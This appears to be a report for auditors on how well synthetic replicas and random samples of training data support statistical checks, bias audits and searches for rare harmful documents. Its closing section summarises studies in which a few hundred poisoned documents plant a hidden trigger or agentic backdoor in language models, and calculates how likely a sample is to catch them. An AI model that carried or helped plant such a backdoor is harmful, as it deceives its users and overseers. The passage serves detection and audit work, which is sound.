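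Some evidence supports this optimism. *Developing synthetic microdata through machine learning for firm-level business surveys* (Cisneros, Wojan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of CenSyn, a tree-based synthesiser developed for the Census Bureau. For selected averages and population totals in a large household survey, synthesis caused less error on average than inaccurate answers did. But averages and totals were already easier to reproduce than other results. The "lower bound" is also a forecast about better methods, so a careless synthesiser could still do worse than the bureau's old one.

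### How many real records is a replica worth?

An error of 24 per cent is hard to interpret without an alternative to compare it with. Little, Elliot and Allmendinger (2022) provide a comparison in *Comparing the Utility and Disclosure Risk of Synthetic Data with Samples* by finding the random sample of real records that would be about as useful as a given synthetic dataset.

They used census files from Canada, Fiji, Rwanda and the UK, each with about 31,000 to 104,000 records. They drew random samples of 22 sizes from each file, ranging from 0.1 to 99 per cent of the records, and repeated each draw 100 times. They also made replicas with three synthesisers on their default settings. Synthpop uses decision trees. DataSynthesizer uses the PrivBayes method, which builds a dataset from small tables, with optional differential privacy. CTGAN trains one neural network to generate records and another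 to tell them from real ones.

The researchers scored every sample and replica for usefulness by combining two measures. One was the confidence interval overlap for regressions that predicted marital status and whether people owned or rented their homes. The other compared counts in simple tables by dividing the smaller count by the larger. If the real file had 100 widows and the replica had 80, the ratio would be 0.8.

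They measured disclosure risk by imagining an intruder who knows that someone is in the census and knows a few facts about them, such as their age, sex and marital status. The intruder looks up matching records to guess something sensitive, such as the person's religion. The risk score reflects how much better these guesses are than guesses based on the overall distribution. The table gives the range of equivalent sample sizes across the four countries.

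| Synthesiser | Sample of equal usefulness | Sample of equal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Synthpop | 10–30% | 1–20% |
| DataSynthesizer, no differential privacy | 1–20% | 0.25–10% |
| DataSynthesizer, epsilon of 10 | 0.1–0.5% | under 0.1% to 10% |
| DataSynthesizer, epsilon of 1 | under 0.25% | under 0.25% |
| CTGAN | 0.1–1% | under 0.1% to 4% |

Synthpop did best. For Canada, its replica was as useful as a sample of 20 to 30 per cent but only as risky as one of 2 to 3 per cent. For the UK, its replica was about as useful and as risky as a sample of 10 to 20 per cent. CTGAN's replicas for the UK and Fiji were less useful than a 0.5 per cent sample but at least as risky as a 2 per cent one.

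Differential privacy made the synthetic data much less useful. With an epsilon of 1, DataSynthesizer's replicas were no more useful than about a hundred real records. Little and colleagues say that even an epsilon of 10 greatly reduced usefulness with little effect on risk. That fits the UK file, where the risk score fell only from 0.44 to 0.42, but not the Canadian and Rwandan files, where it fell by almost half.

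Little and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison. The census files were themselves samples of the population, so the results may not carry over to a full census. The risk scores understate the risk from random samples because they don't count the chance that an intruder might recognise a real person's record. The scores also assume that the intruder already knows the person is in the data. This makes sense for a census, which is supposed to include everyone, but in other datasets, such as a list of a clinic's patients, being included can itself be sensitive.

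An auditor should also be careful with this study's percentages, because the precision of an estimate from a random sample depends mainly on how many records the sample contains, not on the sampling fraction. Twenty per cent of a census file in the study was at most about 21,000 records, while 0.25 per cent of ten billion documents is 25 million. Differential privacy would also reduce accuracy less in a larger dataset, since a given amount of noise matters less when the counts are larger. But a larger dataset would not restore a relationship that the generator leaves out.

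Two datasets with the same usefulness score can also fail in different ways. The errors in a random sample come from chance, and an auditor can calculate how large they are likely to be. A replica may be nearly perfect for some questions and badly wrong for others, and an auditor cannot tell which from its average score.

### Re-running published research

Researchers using a synthetic dataset often care less about exact numbers than about whether they would reach the same conclusions as with the real data. Rosenblatt, Herman and colleagues (2022) tested differentially private synthetic data for this in *Epistemic Parity*. They collected findings from published papers and expressed each as a statement a computer could check, for example that people who tried marijuana before alcohol or cigarettes were more likely to be Black than white. Epistemic parity is the share of synthetic datasets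 in which a finding comes out the same way as in the real data. If a finding holds in the real data and in 200 of 250 synthetic datasets, its parity is 80 per cent.

The researchers tested about 100 findings from eight social science papers, using six private synthesisers with epsilon values from about 0.05 to 7.4. Some synthesisers achieved high parity for five of the eight papers, and all six reproduced every tested finding from two of those papers.

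The failures had several causes. One difficult paper, on high school football and later depression, had 27 variables, weak relationships between them and only 1,762 people. Another had just six variables but almost 300,000 records. Most synthesisers could not produce any data within the six-hour limit for a paper with 57 variables. Every method failed at every privacy level to reproduce a few findings, such as the average number of years people had spent in school. Rosenblatt and colleagues explain that these findings gave specific values for variables with many possible values, and that noise made them too inaccurate.

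Changing epsilon made little difference. Most of the easy findings held even under strong privacy protection, and the hard ones still failed when protection was weak. The researchers suspect that the structure of the synthesis model matters more than the amount of noise. Differential privacy destroyed most of the data's usefulness in the census study, but that study penalised errors in size. Most of the published findings here needed only two quantities to stay in the same order, so a gap of 20 points could shrink to 5 and still count as a success.

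The test also favoured synthetic data in other ways. Rosenblatt and colleagues synthesised only the variables that each paper used, such as 57 of the more than 7,000 in one education survey. A developer might not know an auditor's questions when making the replica. The team also started from findings already made in real data, so they could not measure how often someone exploring the synthetic data would find something false.

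More recent work without differential privacy has had better results. In *Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?*, Kapar, Günther and colleagues (2025) used adversarial random forests, a tree-based synthesiser, to make 2,000 synthetic datasets for each of six health studies, then repeated the studies' analyses on them. The results mostly stayed close to the originals. In a study of heart attacks in people aged 45 or younger, the average interval overlap was above 0.8 for both the summary table and a set of regressions.

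Synthetic data reproduced small groups less accurately. Only six people in that study's comparison group had high blood pressure, but the typical synthetic dataset had 13. Seven extra cases among roughly 1,200 people would hardly matter to someone estimating prevalence, but they would matter to someone studying people with high blood pressure, because that subgroup more than doubled in size and at least seven of its 13 members had no real counterpart.

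The same researchers found a large improvement when they prepared the data for a specific analysis. One of the studies examined loneliness during the Covid-19 pandemic and had 47 variables, many of them answers to individual questions about mood. When the researchers synthesised all 47 and then added up the answers into scores, the average interval overlap was 0.29. It rose to 0.60 when they calculated the scores first and synthesised only the nine variables the analysis needed.

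Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025), in *Should we synthesize more than we need*, found little harm from including more variables in a replica than an analysis needs. They took 12 medical datasets, chose the variables needed for one analysis of each, added others in more than 6,000 combinations, and made replicas with seven synthesisers. For five of the seven, the extra variables had no significant effect on how well the replicas reproduced regression results, and the effects they did find were small.

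The loneliness study had both reduced the number of variables and calculated the scores before synthesis. The second change may have mattered more, because small errors in the links between many separate answers can add up to a large error in a total score. An auditor who wants to study a score, such as a rating of how flattering each answer is, should therefore ask the developer to calculate it on the real data before making the replica.

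### What this suggests about a text corpus

None of these studies used text, so we can only infer how their results apply to a training corpus. The safest guess is that a good text replica would preserve the shares of common categories, such as the proportion of conversations about health or of web pages in French. These shares correspond to the counts and averages that usually survived in tables. The shares of rare categories would be much less reliable.

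Relationships between variables would probably weaken unless the developer designed the generator to preserve them, so a relationship's absence from a replica would be weak evidence that it is absent from the real data. Relationships across time would be especially likely to weaken if the generator wrote each conversation separately. Even the Census Bureau's synthesiser, which took account of a person's earnings in the previous year, often failed to preserve relationships across time.

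In a close parallel to the minimum wage example, an auditor might match a list of websites known for false medical claims to the web addresses in a replica. If the generator was built without the list, the synthetic pages from those sites might contain no more false claims than any other synthetic pages. A program that judges the synthetic pages by their content would be more likely to work, because the generator was designed to imitate content.

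False findings were rare in the tables of the SIPP Synthetic Beta, but they may not be rare in synthetic text. The bureau fitted its regressions to the confidential data, whereas a text generator could add associations from its earlier training on public data. For instance, it could make nurses female more often than the private documents do. A positive finding in a text replica therefore needs checking as much as a negative one.

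Developers could report sample equivalence for text, as Little and colleagues did for census files. They would calculate the auditor's chosen statistics on the replica and on random samples of the corpus, then state how large a sample is needed to match the replica's accuracy. A replica that matched a sample of only 200 documents would be a poor substitute for the corpus, even if its text looked realistic.

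Such a test would still cover only the chosen statistics. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that this is a basic problem with using replication studies to validate synthetic data. Success on one set of analyses does not generally guarantee success on another, although mathematicians can prove a connection in some simple cases. If the auditor can name every analysis in advance, the developer could run them on the real data and share the results without making a replica. A replica is more useful to an auditor who does not yet know which analyses to run, but nobody will have checked whether it gives accurate results for them. Kulynych and colleagues accept this exploratory use of synthetic data to generate plausible hypotheses, provided that everyone involved knows the results may not be valid.

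## Do bias audits still work on synthetic or sampled data?

Bias audits are hard to do accurately with synthetic data. An auditor compares how a model treats two groups of people, so the result depends on the relationship between group and prediction, and synthesis often weakens relationships between variables. In most experiments so far, synthetic data has made biased models look fairer than they are. The clearest exceptions are experiments in which researchers built the generator to preserve the figures the auditor wanted to measure. Random samples of real records do better, although small samples give imprecise results.

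In the European Union, a provider's right to use real personal records to test an AI system for bias can depend on whether synthetic data would work. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, adds an Article 4a on bias testing. Under the text given in *AI Act Documents*, the article lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, to detect bias only if they cannot do so effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data".

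### How auditors measure a disparity

The simplest parity metric is the statistical parity difference, also called demographic parity. It compares how often two groups receive a favourable prediction:

SPD = P(favourable | disadvantaged group) − P(favourable | other group)

Suppose a model predicts whether people on parole will reoffend. It predicts that 155 of 500 Black parolees (31 per cent) and 190 of 500 white parolees (38 per cent) will not reoffend. The statistical parity difference (SPD) is 0.31 − 0.38 = −0.07. Zero would mean parity, and the negative value means that the model gives Black parolees the favourable prediction less often.

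This metric doesn't measure whether the predictions are correct, but others do. The equal opportunity difference is the gap between the groups' true positive rates, meaning the share of people with a positive outcome for whom the model predicted one. The average odds difference is the average of that gap and the gap in false positive rates. If one group's true positive rate is 5 percentage points lower than the other's and its false positive rate is 3 points lower, the average odds difference is −0.04.

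### An experiment with degraded data

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models for racial bias. One model predicted whether people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend within three years, using records of about 26,000 people. The other predicted which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance, using about 222,000 survey records. They trained each model on 70 per cent of the records and kept the other 30 per cent for the audit. They measured the disparity in the full audit set, with a 95 per cent confidence interval, and treated this baseline as the truth. They repeated the process over 100 random splits of the data.

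They then gave simulated auditors one of three levels of access:

- Summary tables only. For each group, the auditor sees how many predictions of each kind were right and wrong, a table known as a confusion matrix.
- Individual records with the model's predictions, or the ability to obtain them.
- Individual records without predictions. The auditor knows what type of model the developer used and its settings, and trains a copy.

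For the second and third levels, the researchers replaced the real records with synthetic ones, making 100 datasets with each of four generators: PrivBayes, CTGAN, the Gaussian copula and CopulaGAN. The Gaussian copula models each variable separately, then joins the variables using their correlations. CopulaGAN combines this approach with CTGAN's neural networks. Only PrivBayes added noise for differential privacy.

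The table shows how often an estimate fell inside the baseline interval. It covers three of the generators and one metric for each model (SPD for the parole model and average odds difference for the insurance model).

| Data used to measure the disparity | Predictions available | Auditor trained a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Random 30% of the audit set | 64–72% | 65–70% |
| Random 20% | 50–59% | 52–58% |
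| Random 3% | 18–24% | 19–26% |
| Synthetic data | under 1% to 7% | under 1% to 8% |

Even a random 3 per cent of the real records, about 230 people for the parole model, did better than the synthetic data. Size does not explain the difference, because the synthetic datasets had 7,500 records each for the parole model and 20,000 each for the insurance model, at least as many as the 30 per cent samples.

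The sampled and synthetic data also produced different kinds of error. An estimate from 30 per cent of the records has a standard error about 1.8 times that of an estimate from all of them, so chance alone should put about 72 per cent of such estimates inside the baseline interval. The observed figures are close to that. Estimates from the samples were usually right on average, with errors in both directions, but the synthetic data understated the disparity whenever the real data showed one. Estimates from PrivBayes data always indicated parity, and their confidence intervals were the same for models with small and large disparities.

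Zaccour and colleagues also report results for the Gaussian copula and for other metrics, and some of these results look much better. For the equal opportunity difference in the original parole model, up to 84 per cent of estimates from PrivBayes data fell inside the baseline interval. This is weak evidence for the method, because a generator whose data always show parity will look accurate whenever the true gap is close to zero.

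Small random samples can still mislead an auditor. When the true SPD was −0.07, more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people and 25 per cent of samples of 500 gave a positive value, which would suggest bias against white parolees. The usual formula for sampling error gives only about 1 per cent for 1,000 people. The simulation's figure was probably higher because it also resampled each dataset many times and retrained the model on different splits, so it may overstate the risk for an auditor with one sample and one model.

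Real records can also lose their value for an audit if the developer removes columns. When auditors obtained predictions from records missing one of the 18 input variables, an average of 60 per cent of estimates fell inside the baseline interval. With six missing, the average was 26 per cent. A developer might remove columns for good privacy reasons, and an auditor who did not know the full list of inputs could not tell that any were missing.

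### How the researchers made the large disparities

Both original models had fairly small racial disparities. To test larger ones, Zaccour and colleagues changed the race labels, assigning 95 per cent of the people with positive predictions to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the privileged group. In these cases, almost no estimate from synthetic data fell inside the baseline interval.

This bias is unusual because the new race labels depended on the model's output. In real data, a model usually treats groups differently because race is linked to its inputs, such as prior arrests or income, and a generator has many chances to learn those links. Here, a generator that had not seen the model's predictions could reproduce the disparity only through the inputs that drove them. The description of the synthesis step does not specify whether the generators saw the predictions.

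The large-disparity results are therefore weak evidence of how much of a realistic disparity would be preserved. They also make random samples look better than they should, since a gap that large will show up in almost any sample. The results for the original models are more informative. Synthetic data did poorly on those models too, at least on the main metrics, but some generators came closer. With the Gaussian copula, 14 per cent of the SPD estimates for the parole model fell inside the baseline interval when predictions were available, and 34 per cent did when the auditor trained a copy.

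### Private summary tables

Auditors with the least data often got the best results. Zaccour and colleagues made the confusion matrices differentially private by adding random noise. With the full audit sets and an epsilon of 0.5, which gives strong privacy protection, every estimate fell inside the baseline interval. With an epsilon of 0.05, between 63 and 99 per cent of estimates did.

The noise has little effect because the tables contain only a few counts, and those counts are large. At an epsilon of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people per count. In the example with 1,000 parolees, noise of this size would typically move the SPD by just under 1 percentage point, while sampling error would move it by about 3.

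Tables based on only 1,000 people were less reliable. At an epsilon of 1, between 20 and 65 per cent of estimates fell inside the baseline interval. The small sample caused most of this loss, since 1,000 records with no noise would do little better. The researchers judged that an epsilon of 0.5 or more was still very unlikely to lead auditors to the wrong conclusion. Noise would matter more for small subgroups, such as Black women over 60.

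Tables like these have already served as evidence. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only confusion matrices to investigate an algorithm that flagged possible childcare benefits fraud, and its analysis supported a finding of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. But an auditor with only the tables cannot determine why a disparity exists or examine groups the tables leave out. Zaccour and colleagues therefore want developers to publish such tables as a minimum and also give auditors access to individual records.

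### Why synthesis hides disparities

Generators often simplify the data by linking two variables only through a third, as PrivBayes linked age to income only through schooling. Suppose a generator records how race relates to prior arrests and how prior arrests relate to the model's predictions, but has no direct link between race and predictions. In the real data, 50 per cent of Black parolees and 40 per cent of white parolees have a prior arrest, and people with one are 20 percentage points less likely to receive a favourable prediction. The disparity that survives in the synthetic data is the product of the two links:

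(0.50 − 0.40) × (−0.20) = −0.02

If the real disparity is −0.07, the synthetic data has lost the other 5 points, which came through variables such as age and employment. A longer chain would weaken the disparity further, because each extra link multiplies it by another fraction.

This simplification harms minority groups more. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) compared how PrivBayes and two newer private methods, MST and AIM, synthesise census survey records of nearly 490,000 Americans, about ten times as many of them white as Black. MST connects the variables in a tree, with no loops. AIM works in rounds, selecting tables to measure that its current synthetic data reproduces poorly. The researchers compared every two-variable table in the synthetic data with the real one, separately for each group.

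AIM was the most accurate, but its tables had errors about four times as large for Black men as for white men at an epsilon of 10. For PrivBayes the ratio was about 2.7. A version of AIM with no privacy noise had a similar ratio, so noise was not the main cause. Experiments with artificial data showed two other causes that can add up. A small group provides fewer records to learn from, and a generator may use a structure that suits the majority but is too simple for the minority.

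Fitting a separate generator to each group cut the error for Black men by almost half with AIM at an epsilon of 10. At an epsilon of 1, it helped AIM very little and did not improve MST's data on Black men at all, because the noise was large compared with the smaller group's counts. The method also requires the developer to know in advance which groups the auditor will compare.

### Studies with more favourable results

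Yuan and Wang (2025) seem to contradict all this in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, where they call synthetic data "a good approximation of the original data in terms of fairness". They propose that an auditor receive the real records, make a private synthetic version, delete the originals and test future models on the synthetic data. They tried this with an MST-style generator at an epsilon of 1, using datasets on income, reoffending and diabetes. They tested five models on six measures of the gap between men and women and averaged the results over 100 synthetic datasets.

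Their own figures do not support this. One model had a demographic parity gap of 19.3 percentage points on the real income data and 1.1 points on the synthetic data. Across the five models, 12 of the 30 gaps were larger than 10 points on the real data. All 12 were below 10 points on the synthetic data, so an auditor who used 10 points as the limit would have missed every violation. Eleven of the 12 shrank by more than two-thirds.

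Yuan and Wang reached a favourable verdict because the average difference between real and synthetic gaps was below 0.1 for every model. This standard is easy to meet when many of the real gaps are small. A dataset that showed no gap on any measure would have met it for four of the five models.

Synthetic data can occasionally create a disparity as well as hide one. In the reoffending data, the gap between men and women in true positive rates rose from 1.8 to 8.3 points and the gap in false positive rates rose from 2.5 to 8.0, while the demographic parity gap fell from 13.1 to 8.1. In the real data, the gap between men and women mostly disappeared after accounting for who had reoffended. In the synthetic data, it stayed at about 8 points either way, which suggests that the generator had lost much of the link between people's characteristics and whether they reoffended.

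*P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. In its scheme, the company runs its model on its own records and adds the predictions to the data before synthesis. It then sets the generator to preserve the tables that link group, true outcome and prediction. The researchers tested this with MST and AIM on two sets of US income data. At an epsilon of 10, the audits came close to the true disparities on three parity metrics. The audits were less accurate at smaller epsilons, and on the larger dataset their accuracy was unstable at intermediate ones.

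Their comparison makes the scheme look especially good because the rival auditor invents people by choosing every characteristic at random. It therefore queries the model about unrealistic combinations and gets a misleading answer however many queries it makes. But data from the wrong population can mislead an audit even when the records are real, and can be worse than synthetic data from the right population. When the researchers audited a model trained on Californians' incomes with real records from other states, the error in demographic parity averaged 0.13, although the true value was 0.01.

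The researchers also tested randomised response, which keeps the real records but changes some values at random. It too gave good results at an epsilon of 10. At that setting, however, their formula gives a yes-or-no value less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of changing, so auditing this data is almost the same as auditing the real records.

*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different case, in which a company has no record of its customers' race or sex. Its method joins the company's data to an outside source, such as a census, through a variable that both contain. For example, if a bank knows its customers' occupations and the census shows the racial mix of each occupation, the method can assign a plausible race to each synthetic customer. On three standard datasets, the resulting fairness metrics were mostly close to the real ones and usually closer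 than those from CTGAN, even though CTGAN was trained on the complete records.

This worked partly because the shared variables were informative. In one test the shared variable was household relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife" that reveal sex. The method assumes that, among people with the same value of the shared variable, race or sex has no further connection to the company's data. With a less informative variable, the audit would miss more of the disparity.

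### What explains the disagreement?

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Generator | Model's predictions in the data before synthesis? | Epsilon | Disparities in the synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaccour and colleagues | PrivBayes | Not specified | 1 or 5 | Hidden |
| Zaccour and colleagues | Gaussian copula, CTGAN, CopulaGAN | Not specified | No privacy noise | Understated |
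| Yuan and Wang | MST-style | No | 1 | Large gaps mostly hidden |
| Garcia Bourrée and colleagues | MST, AIM | Yes, and deliberately preserved | Mostly 10 | Close to the real ones |
| Ramineni and colleagues | Joined tables | No | No privacy noise | Mostly close |

Yuan and Wang's figures agree with those of the critics, so their apparent success comes from how researchers scored the results. Privacy settings explain less of the differences in results than one might expect. Generators without privacy noise also understated disparities, and raising PrivBayes's epsilon from 1 to 5 made almost no difference, although P2NIA's results did depend on a large epsilon. Sample size cannot explain much either, because P2NIA gave accurate results with only 5,000 synthetic records.

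The results most likely differ because of what each generator had to preserve. P2NIA worked because the researchers told its generators to preserve the relationships that the parity metrics depend on. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Yuan and Wang made their synthetic data more accurate by telling their generator to keep the link between sex and the true outcome. No study has varied this factor alone, so some of P2NIA's advantage may come from its newer generators or its weaker privacy protection.

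If this explanation is right, P2NIA does not make synthetic data a general substitute for real data. Group, outcome and prediction each have two possible values, so the table that links them has only eight counts, the same ones that make up the two groups' confusion matrices. The company could add noise to these counts and send them directly to the auditor, which is the method that worked so well for Zaccour and colleagues. The synthetic records are convenient, but an auditor who used them to study a different group or outcome would have no reason to expect the same accuracy.

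The experiment by Zaccour and colleagues does not fully support their conclusion that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness evaluations. They did not test MST, AIM, or a generator based on decision trees, the type that did best in the census comparison by Little and colleagues. A better generator might preserve more of a disparity without special instructions, but the auditor would still need someone with the real data to confirm that it had.

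### Why a hidden disparity is worse than a noisy estimate

An auditor can estimate random error and reduce it. Suppose the true SPD is −0.07 and a sample of 1,000 real records gives an estimate of −0.02. The confidence interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.04, so the auditor would know that a substantial disparity was still possible and could ask for more records. If 100 synthetic datasets all gave estimates near −0.02, the auditor would have no sign that the disparity might be larger.

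Auditors can correct consistent underestimates by scaling up the results only if they know how large the underestimates are. Across the 12 large gaps Yuan and Wang measured, the synthetic data retained between 3 and 62 per cent of the original gap, and finding the percentage for each one required a comparison with the real data.

If an audit wrongly suggests bias, the developer has the real records and good reason to disprove the finding. But the developer has no reason to object when an audit wrongly suggests parity, and the people whom the model disadvantages will probably never hear about the error. Developers would also have an incentive to offer auditors whichever kind of data hides the most bias.

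A plain-language summary of *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025) advises taking a disparity seriously even if it comes from imperfect data. This is sensible because most of the flaws in the study made disparities look smaller. Such findings still need checking, though, as the reoffending data shows.

When a developer offers a choice, an auditor of bias should usually prefer real records to synthetic ones. More data may also help more than access to the model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to estimate the fairness gaps of 1,650 simulated models. Extra queries to each model, and a larger network to analyse the answers, improved the estimates more than access to the model's internal layers did. The simulated models had only five inputs, so the finding may not apply to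 large language models.

### When the auditor trains a copy of the model

Most of these experiments replaced the data that auditors use to test a model. The third level of access in *Access Denied* is closest to an audit based on training data, because the auditor has records and a recipe but no predictions. The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net faced a similar situation in 2023, when it reconstructed an algorithm that the country's family benefits agency used to detect fraud. Without real records, the group tested its reconstruction on invented typical cases.

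With real records, copying worked about as well as having the original predictions, provided the auditor had enough data. Zaccour and colleagues used 70 per cent of each auditor's records to train the copy, which left 30 per cent for measuring the disparity. An auditor of the parole model would need about 2.6 times as many records as the baseline audit to get at least 90 per cent of estimates inside the baseline interval.

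Copies were also more sensitive to flaws in the data. The researchers deleted 1 per cent of the disadvantaged group's values for the five most important inputs. An average of 72 per cent of estimates then fell inside the baseline interval if the auditor had the model's predictions, compared with 25 per cent if the auditor trained a copy. Part of that difference comes from having fewer records left for testing.

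With synthetic records, copying the model failed about as badly as the other method. The records understate the disparity, so a copy trained on them learns too little bias, and the auditor then tests that copy on more of the same data. Using real records would fix the test, but the copy would still have learned too little bias.

An auditor of a chatbot could try something similar with fine-tuning data, for example by training a small public model on the developer's preference comparisons and checking whether it treats speakers of different dialects differently. If the real raters had marked down answers written in African American English, a synthetic replica of the comparisons might reproduce that pattern only weakly, and a model trained on it would look fairer than the chatbot. A random sample would preserve the pattern on average, but the auditor would need enough examples in that dialect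 to detect it. None of these studies tested this on a language model, and a small model might not learn the same biases as a large one even from identical data.

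## What can a random sample of a corpus show, and what will it miss?

A random sample can measure how common something is with almost the same precision whether the corpus holds a hundred million documents or ten billion. It is much less reliable for finding rare items, because the chance that it contains a particular document equals the sampling fraction. A sample that measures prevalence very well may still miss a few hundred dangerous documents.

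### Estimating how common something is

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 preference comparisons at random and finds that raters chose the flattering answer in 30 per cent of them. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) · √(1 − f)

Here p is the share in the sample, n is the number of records sampled and f is the sampling fraction. For a share of 30 per cent in a sample of 10,000 records, the first factor is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10,000), or about 0.46 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 29.1 to 30.9 per cent.

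The size of the corpus affects only the second factor, which is close to 1 unless the sample is a large part of the corpus. According to ReStore, an online guide to survey methods, this factor reduces the standard error by 0.5 per cent for a sample of one record in 100 and by 5 per cent for one in ten. Smith (2004), in *A Sample/Population Size Activity*, calls this a crucial statistical insight. Corpus size has so little effect because, if raters chose flattery in 30 per cent of all comparisons, each random draw has a 30 per cent chance of picking such a comparison, however large the corpus is.

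For a rare category, the auditor will usually care about the error relative to the category's size. This is roughly 1/√h, where h is the number of records in the sample that belong to the category. If one document in 10,000 contains medical advice that could kill someone, a sample of 10,000 documents will contain one on average, but it could easily contain none or three. Getting the relative error down to about 10 per cent takes 100 such documents, and therefore a sample of about a million documents.

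### Two audits of web data

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion web images with captions. They looked for personal information in a random sample of 12.8 million entries, or 0.1 per cent of the dataset.

To find résumés, the researchers ran text-recognition software on the images and searched the results for terms such as "resume" and "cover letter". This flagged 3,770 images, of which 3,634 were still available to download. They discarded illegible and obviously fake documents, which left 805. They then looked for a public profile or news item that matched at least three details in each résumé, and found one for 168. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 168,000 such images in the full dataset, and they estimated a range of 136,000 to 200,000.

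They also tested the software that blurs faces in CommonPool. In a random sample of 100,000 images, a second face detector flagged 1,445 in which the software had found no faces. People checked these and confirmed real human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or mistakes. This implies that the blurring missed human faces in between 100 and 119 million images in the full dataset.

The estimate for faces has a relative margin of error of about 9 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for résumés. It is more precise, despite coming from a sample less than a hundredth of the size, because it is based on 854 hits instead of 168.

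These ranges cover only sampling error. Hong and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because the search missed résumés without the chosen keywords, and because some real people have no public profile. Nobody counted the faces that both detectors missed.

CommonPool consists of links, and 21.4 per cent of the images in the subset failed to download in April 2025. The missing images were not a random selection. Images whose captions mentioned credit cards or social security numbers failed slightly more often than average, while those whose captions mentioned résumés failed much less often. A bigger sample would not have helped. Macmillan's *Sampling from large populations* explains that taking more records never fixes a biased method. An auditor of a private corpus should therefore ask for records from the stored copy that the developer trained on, and should consider who draws them.

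For some purposes, an auditor doesn't need an estimate. Hong and colleagues found passports, credit cards with their security codes, and a child's birth certificate in the subset. One real example of each proves that the full dataset contains them, and the researchers note that a single sensitive record can raise a legal question.

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) shows that a very small sample can reveal a large problem. The audit covered 205 collections of text from five public datasets, each collection in one language or pair of languages. Volunteers read up to 100 random lines from each collection and judged whether the text was real language, in the right language and, where relevant, correctly translated. They read between 0.00004 and 0.002 per cent of the sentences in each dataset. Checking 100 lines took from under two minutes to two hours.

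With 100 lines, the margin of error is up to 10 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to distinguish a collection that is 85 per cent correct from one that is 90 per cent correct, but many collections had a far lower share of correct sentences. In CCAligned, a dataset of translated web pages, fewer than 50 per cent of sentences were correct in 44 of the 65 collections that the volunteers checked. In 15 of the 205 collections overall, they found no correct sentences.

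### What it means to find nothing

Kreutzer and colleagues say in their summary that at least 15 collections "have no usable text". For any collection much larger than 100 lines, that goes beyond what the sample can show. If a share p of the lines is usable, the chance that n random lines include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from zero to 3/n when a sample of n records contains no hits. If none of 100 sampled lines is usable, up to 3 per cent of the collection could still be usable. The difference between zero and 3 per cent hardly matters to someone deciding whether to train a translation system on the collection.

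An auditor cannot confirm that a corpus contains nothing dangerous by finding nothing dangerous in a random sample. Suppose a random sample of one million documents contains no instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, which would be 3,000 documents in a corpus of one billion and 30,000 in a corpus of ten billion. These figures are upper limits at 95 per cent confidence, not estimates of how many such documents the corpus contains, because a corpus with that rate would produce an empty sample about one time in 20.

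The upper limit falls only in inverse proportion to the sample size. To lower it from 3,000 documents to 30, the auditor of the billion-document corpus would need about 100 times as many records, roughly a tenth of the corpus.

### The chance of catching 250 documents

Poisoning is hard to detect by sampling because an attacker may need very few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger at every model size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

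The chance that a random sample contains at least one of them is easy to calculate. Each document stays out of the sample with probability 1 − f. All k poisoned documents stay out with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of drawing at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If a corpus contains 250 documents of the kind an auditor is looking for, a random 1 per cent sample has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a 0.1 per cent sample has a 22 per cent chance. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor needs to sample a fraction of about 3/k of the corpus, where k is the number of such documents. With 250 documents, that is 1.2 per cent.

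This formula depends on the sampling fraction, whereas the precision of a prevalence estimate depends on the number of records sampled. The table shows how well a sample of one million documents works as the corpus grows.

| Documents in the corpus | Sampling fraction | Standard error for a category that makes up 30% | Chance of drawing at least one of 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10% | 0.043 points | over 99.9% |
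| 100 million | 1% | 0.046 points | 92% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.046 points | 22% |
| 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.046 points | 2.5% |

It is uncertain whether 250 documents would be enough for today's leading models. GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, about 40 times the size of the largest corpus in the study. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened the effect somewhat.

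*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes poisoning a 100-billion-token corpus for a 4-billion-parameter model at several low rates. When poison made up 0.01 or 0.0005 per cent of the corpus, the trigger worked on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts after the later stages of training. The researchers did only one run at each rate. If attackers do need more documents to poison a larger corpus, a random sample of a given fraction of that corpus would be more likely to contain a poisoned document.

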